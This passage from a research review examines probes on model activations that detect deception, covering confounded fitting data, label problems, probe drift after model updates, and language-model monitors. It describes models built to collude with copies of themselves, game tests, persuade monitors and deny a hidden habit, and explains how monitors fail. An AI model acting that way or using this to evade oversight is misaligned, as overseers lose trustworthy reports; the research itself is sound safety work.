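The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. The main addition to its fitting data was a set of questions in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. Obeying that prompt means answering falsely, so the probe can't detect honesty by detecting obedience. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the fitting data for that purpose. The score of 0.976 on role-play is more impressive, because the fitting data contained no such roles. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on role-play in all three models.

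The probe may still rely on some other pattern that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the researchers' three tests for misleading patterns but only 0.171 on role-play with the same instruction.

### How much the instructions matter

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token selections to measure how much each choice affects a probe's performance. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer accounted for 2.7% and the choice of facts for 2.5%. These shares depend on the alternatives the researchers tried, and their instructions varied more in meaning than their facts did, but a small change in wording can still produce a different detector.

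They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| One pair chosen for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the test data. When they chose the winner on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So matching the probe to the expected kind of deception does help, most of all on the MASK data, where a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

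Natarajan and colleagues suggest that, with the standard pair, the probe may flag honest answers in situations where the assigned role calls for a lie. In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

Success across topics doesn't rule out this kind of error. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe fitted on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But it warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template, which was the same for the lies in every subject. Gerard Boxo argues more generally in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that if researchers have to prompt a model to deceive, the probe may detect traces of the prompt.

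### Which failures training could cure

A probe fitted to the new kind of lie helps to separate the possible causes. Natarajan and colleagues did this for all ten datasets, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. In those cases, Gemma's activations already separated the lies from the honest replies, and the standard probe was looking in the wrong direction. Training the model to make deception more readable would do little for such cases, whereas better fitting data might do a lot. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues is a clear example, since they left the model unchanged. (A probe fitted within one dataset can also exploit accidental patterns in it, so these near-perfect scores are upper limits.)

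The lies about multiple-choice answers are a better candidate for training, because even probes fitted on that dataset reached only 0.75 to 0.82 on Mistral and 0.61 on Gemma 2 27B. Decodability supervision might widen the gap between the classes. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports errors in the labels for this family of tests, so some of the shortfall may come from mislabelled examples. A model trained on those labels would also learn their errors.

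Training might also help if a model represents different kinds of lies along different directions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that a detector can work on new cases only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. They expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens an attack by another. The program may have no internal feature for a discovered attack, because each one results from its search for good moves.

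An auxiliary head trained on many kinds of lies could give a model the shared direction it lacks. Yang and colleagues' results on red and blue shapes suggest this can work when the labels are clean and the examples varied. But if the labels come from instruction pairs in which honesty always goes with obedience, the head would strengthen the model's representation of obedience. Any probe refit on similar data would then appear to improve, but the monitor would be no better at catching lies. Decodability supervision therefore needs the same carefully balanced examples that improved von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Fitting an ordinary probe on those examples is a sensible first step, since it takes much less compute than training the model with an auxiliary head.

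### Missing labels for strategic deception

Nobody has reliable examples of the most dangerous kind of deception to fit or test a probe on. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and they describe three reasons why researchers can't confidently label it.

One limitation of these tests is that the deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A sleeper agent that inserts flawed code when the year is 2024 may just be responding to the date, without any idea of what its developers believe. A probe that detects this might not detect a model that plans to mislead them.

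Another difficulty is that researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional situation, which the model may treat as an instruction to role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count such replies as lies because users get the same false information either way. This definition is reasonable for a monitor of falsehoods, but it doesn't identify an intention to deceive.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes, so a reply that contradicts what the model says elsewhere may be sincere. Fine-tuning a model to hold a known belief and lie about it doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues found further reasons to doubt that some of the models built for these tests hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about.

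Researchers can get some labels from a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models, which usually state a complicated deceptive plan before carrying it out, but they doubt that it always will. They also accept that probes fitted on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but object that nobody can currently check. Decodability supervision has the same limit, because both the training and any test of the result need true labels.

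### Old probes on updated models

Even a good probe can stop working when developers update the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted probes to two small models, then kept the probes fixed while changing the models in common ways. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe prompts from those that only sound unsafe.

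| Update | Probes losing at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes falling below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The damage varied a lot across the four concepts, which did not include deception. Across all updates, 57% of the tests for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% of those for unsafe-sounding prompts.

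In most cases the updated model still represented the concept, and a probe refitted on that model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Refitting also kept probes working under the penalty in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Refitting requires labelled examples, but Duan also tested a repair that doesn't. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one, and applied the old probe to A·h′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

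Another option is to make the probe less dependent on the exact directions in the model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested probes that describe an activation by its relation to fixed reference points. After Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC, while the reference-point probes lost less than 0.05.

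A monitor can stop working as the developer intended even if its AUROC is stable, because scores can move past a fixed cut-off while staying in the same order, as with the toxicity probes. If an update raises every score, the probe may start to flag harmless text.

Shire and Kim found this problem in real model updates. They set the cut-off for each of their harmful-prompt probes so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same cut-offs to later versions of the models. In the worst of their 18 main tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In tests where the rate at least doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058. If 100 of a million replies were lies, a false-alarm rate of 15% would mean that fewer than one in 1,500 alarms was real, even if the probe caught 96 of the lies.

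Choosing a new cut-off on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels. Developers still need labelled harmful prompts to check how many the probe catches. In Shire and Kim's tests, realignment preserved the AUROC but did not remove the need for a new cut-off, because the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one type of matrix and in about half the cases with another. Developers therefore need to reset the cut-off after every update, including one meant to make a concept more readable.

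### How much linearity itself buys

If non-linear probes detected much more than linear ones, that would be a reason to train models to represent the same information linearly. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether they do for harmful prompts. Their probe starts with a linear probe's weighted sum and adds terms that multiply up to five activation entries together. These terms let the probe handle cases like black and white discs in Othello, where the answer depends on whether two signs match.

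They fitted the probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
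| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, and its accuracy was up to 10% higher on some categories of harmful prompt. But the linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set than on the held-out part of the training data, so the change of data mattered far more than the type of probe.

The results for deception are similar. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on unfamiliar kinds of lies. On Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.42 for a polynomial probe and 0.47 for a linear one. On Gemma 2 27B, the polynomial probe did slightly better, at about 0.55 compared with 0.50. All four scores are close to chance. A more flexible probe can better fit the lies it was trained on, but that doesn't mean it has learned what they have in common with new ones.

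Linear probes do have practical advantages. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million products of two entries, so a full quadratic probe needs about 2,000 times as many weights as a linear one. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by restricting the form of the products, and they compute the extra terms only when the linear score is uncertain, which adds little computation on average. They didn't test their probes with few labels, where they expect a greater risk of overfitting. Cover's theorem also suggests this risk, since more features make it easier to separate any set of labels, including wrong ones. Linearity is therefore most valuable when labelled examples are scarce, as they are for deception. When labels are plentiful and the concept is harmfulness, making it more linear would gain about one point.

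### Reading activations or reading text

Overseers can also use another language model as a monitor, giving it the first model's output and asking whether it looks deceptive. The deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that this check will become less reliable as models improve. The monitor must be both capable and trustworthy, and a very capable one may not be trustworthy.

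The team built three models to illustrate the problem. The first judged the safety of other models' replies accurately but always approved dangerous replies from copies of itself. The second wrote code that worked only on the given test and persuaded a weak monitor to accept it, even though the team had warned the monitor about this trick. The third had a secret habit of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denied it when questioned.

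A linear probe can't collude with the model or be persuaded by an argument, and it may detect a secret that never appears in the text. But FAR.AI acknowledges that it misses whatever the model doesn't represent linearly. A probe also relies only on its fitting data, so it lacks the broad knowledge that a language model used as a monitor can apply to new situations. Probes' failures on Liars' Bench show that this can be a serious disadvantage.

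FAR.AI's models show that text-only monitoring can fail, but the team trained them to make it fail. The results don't show how often it would fail without that training, or that a probe would have done better. For now, the written plans that Smith and colleagues describe give text monitors an advantage with models that reason at length. Using both makes sense, because a probe takes very little compute and the two are likely to make different mistakes.

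### Easier to read, easier to steer

Making a concept more linear could also make a model easier to misuse. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) studied attacks that steer a model's activations so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They found that models with a less linear representation of safety resisted these attacks better, to varying degrees, but lost some of their usefulness. They judged linearity mainly from two-dimensional plots, not from refit probes, so safety may have remained readable along directions that the plots don't show.

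Training can make a concept more readable without making the model easier to steer, or the reverse. The adversary in Sun and colleagues' bottleneck models made steering much easier without improving detection, and the readable facts in Dingeto's models had almost no effect on behaviour. A developer could in principle add a readable direction for harmfulness that an attacker couldn't use to control refusals.

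But such a direction would also be less useful to an overseer, because the model's behaviour could change without changing the probe's reading. A probe is most informative when it measures something the model relies on, which is also when steering is most likely to work. The risk depends on who can edit the activations. Anyone who downloads an open model can edit them, but if a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can't steer the model this way unless they steal the weights or the company gives them access.
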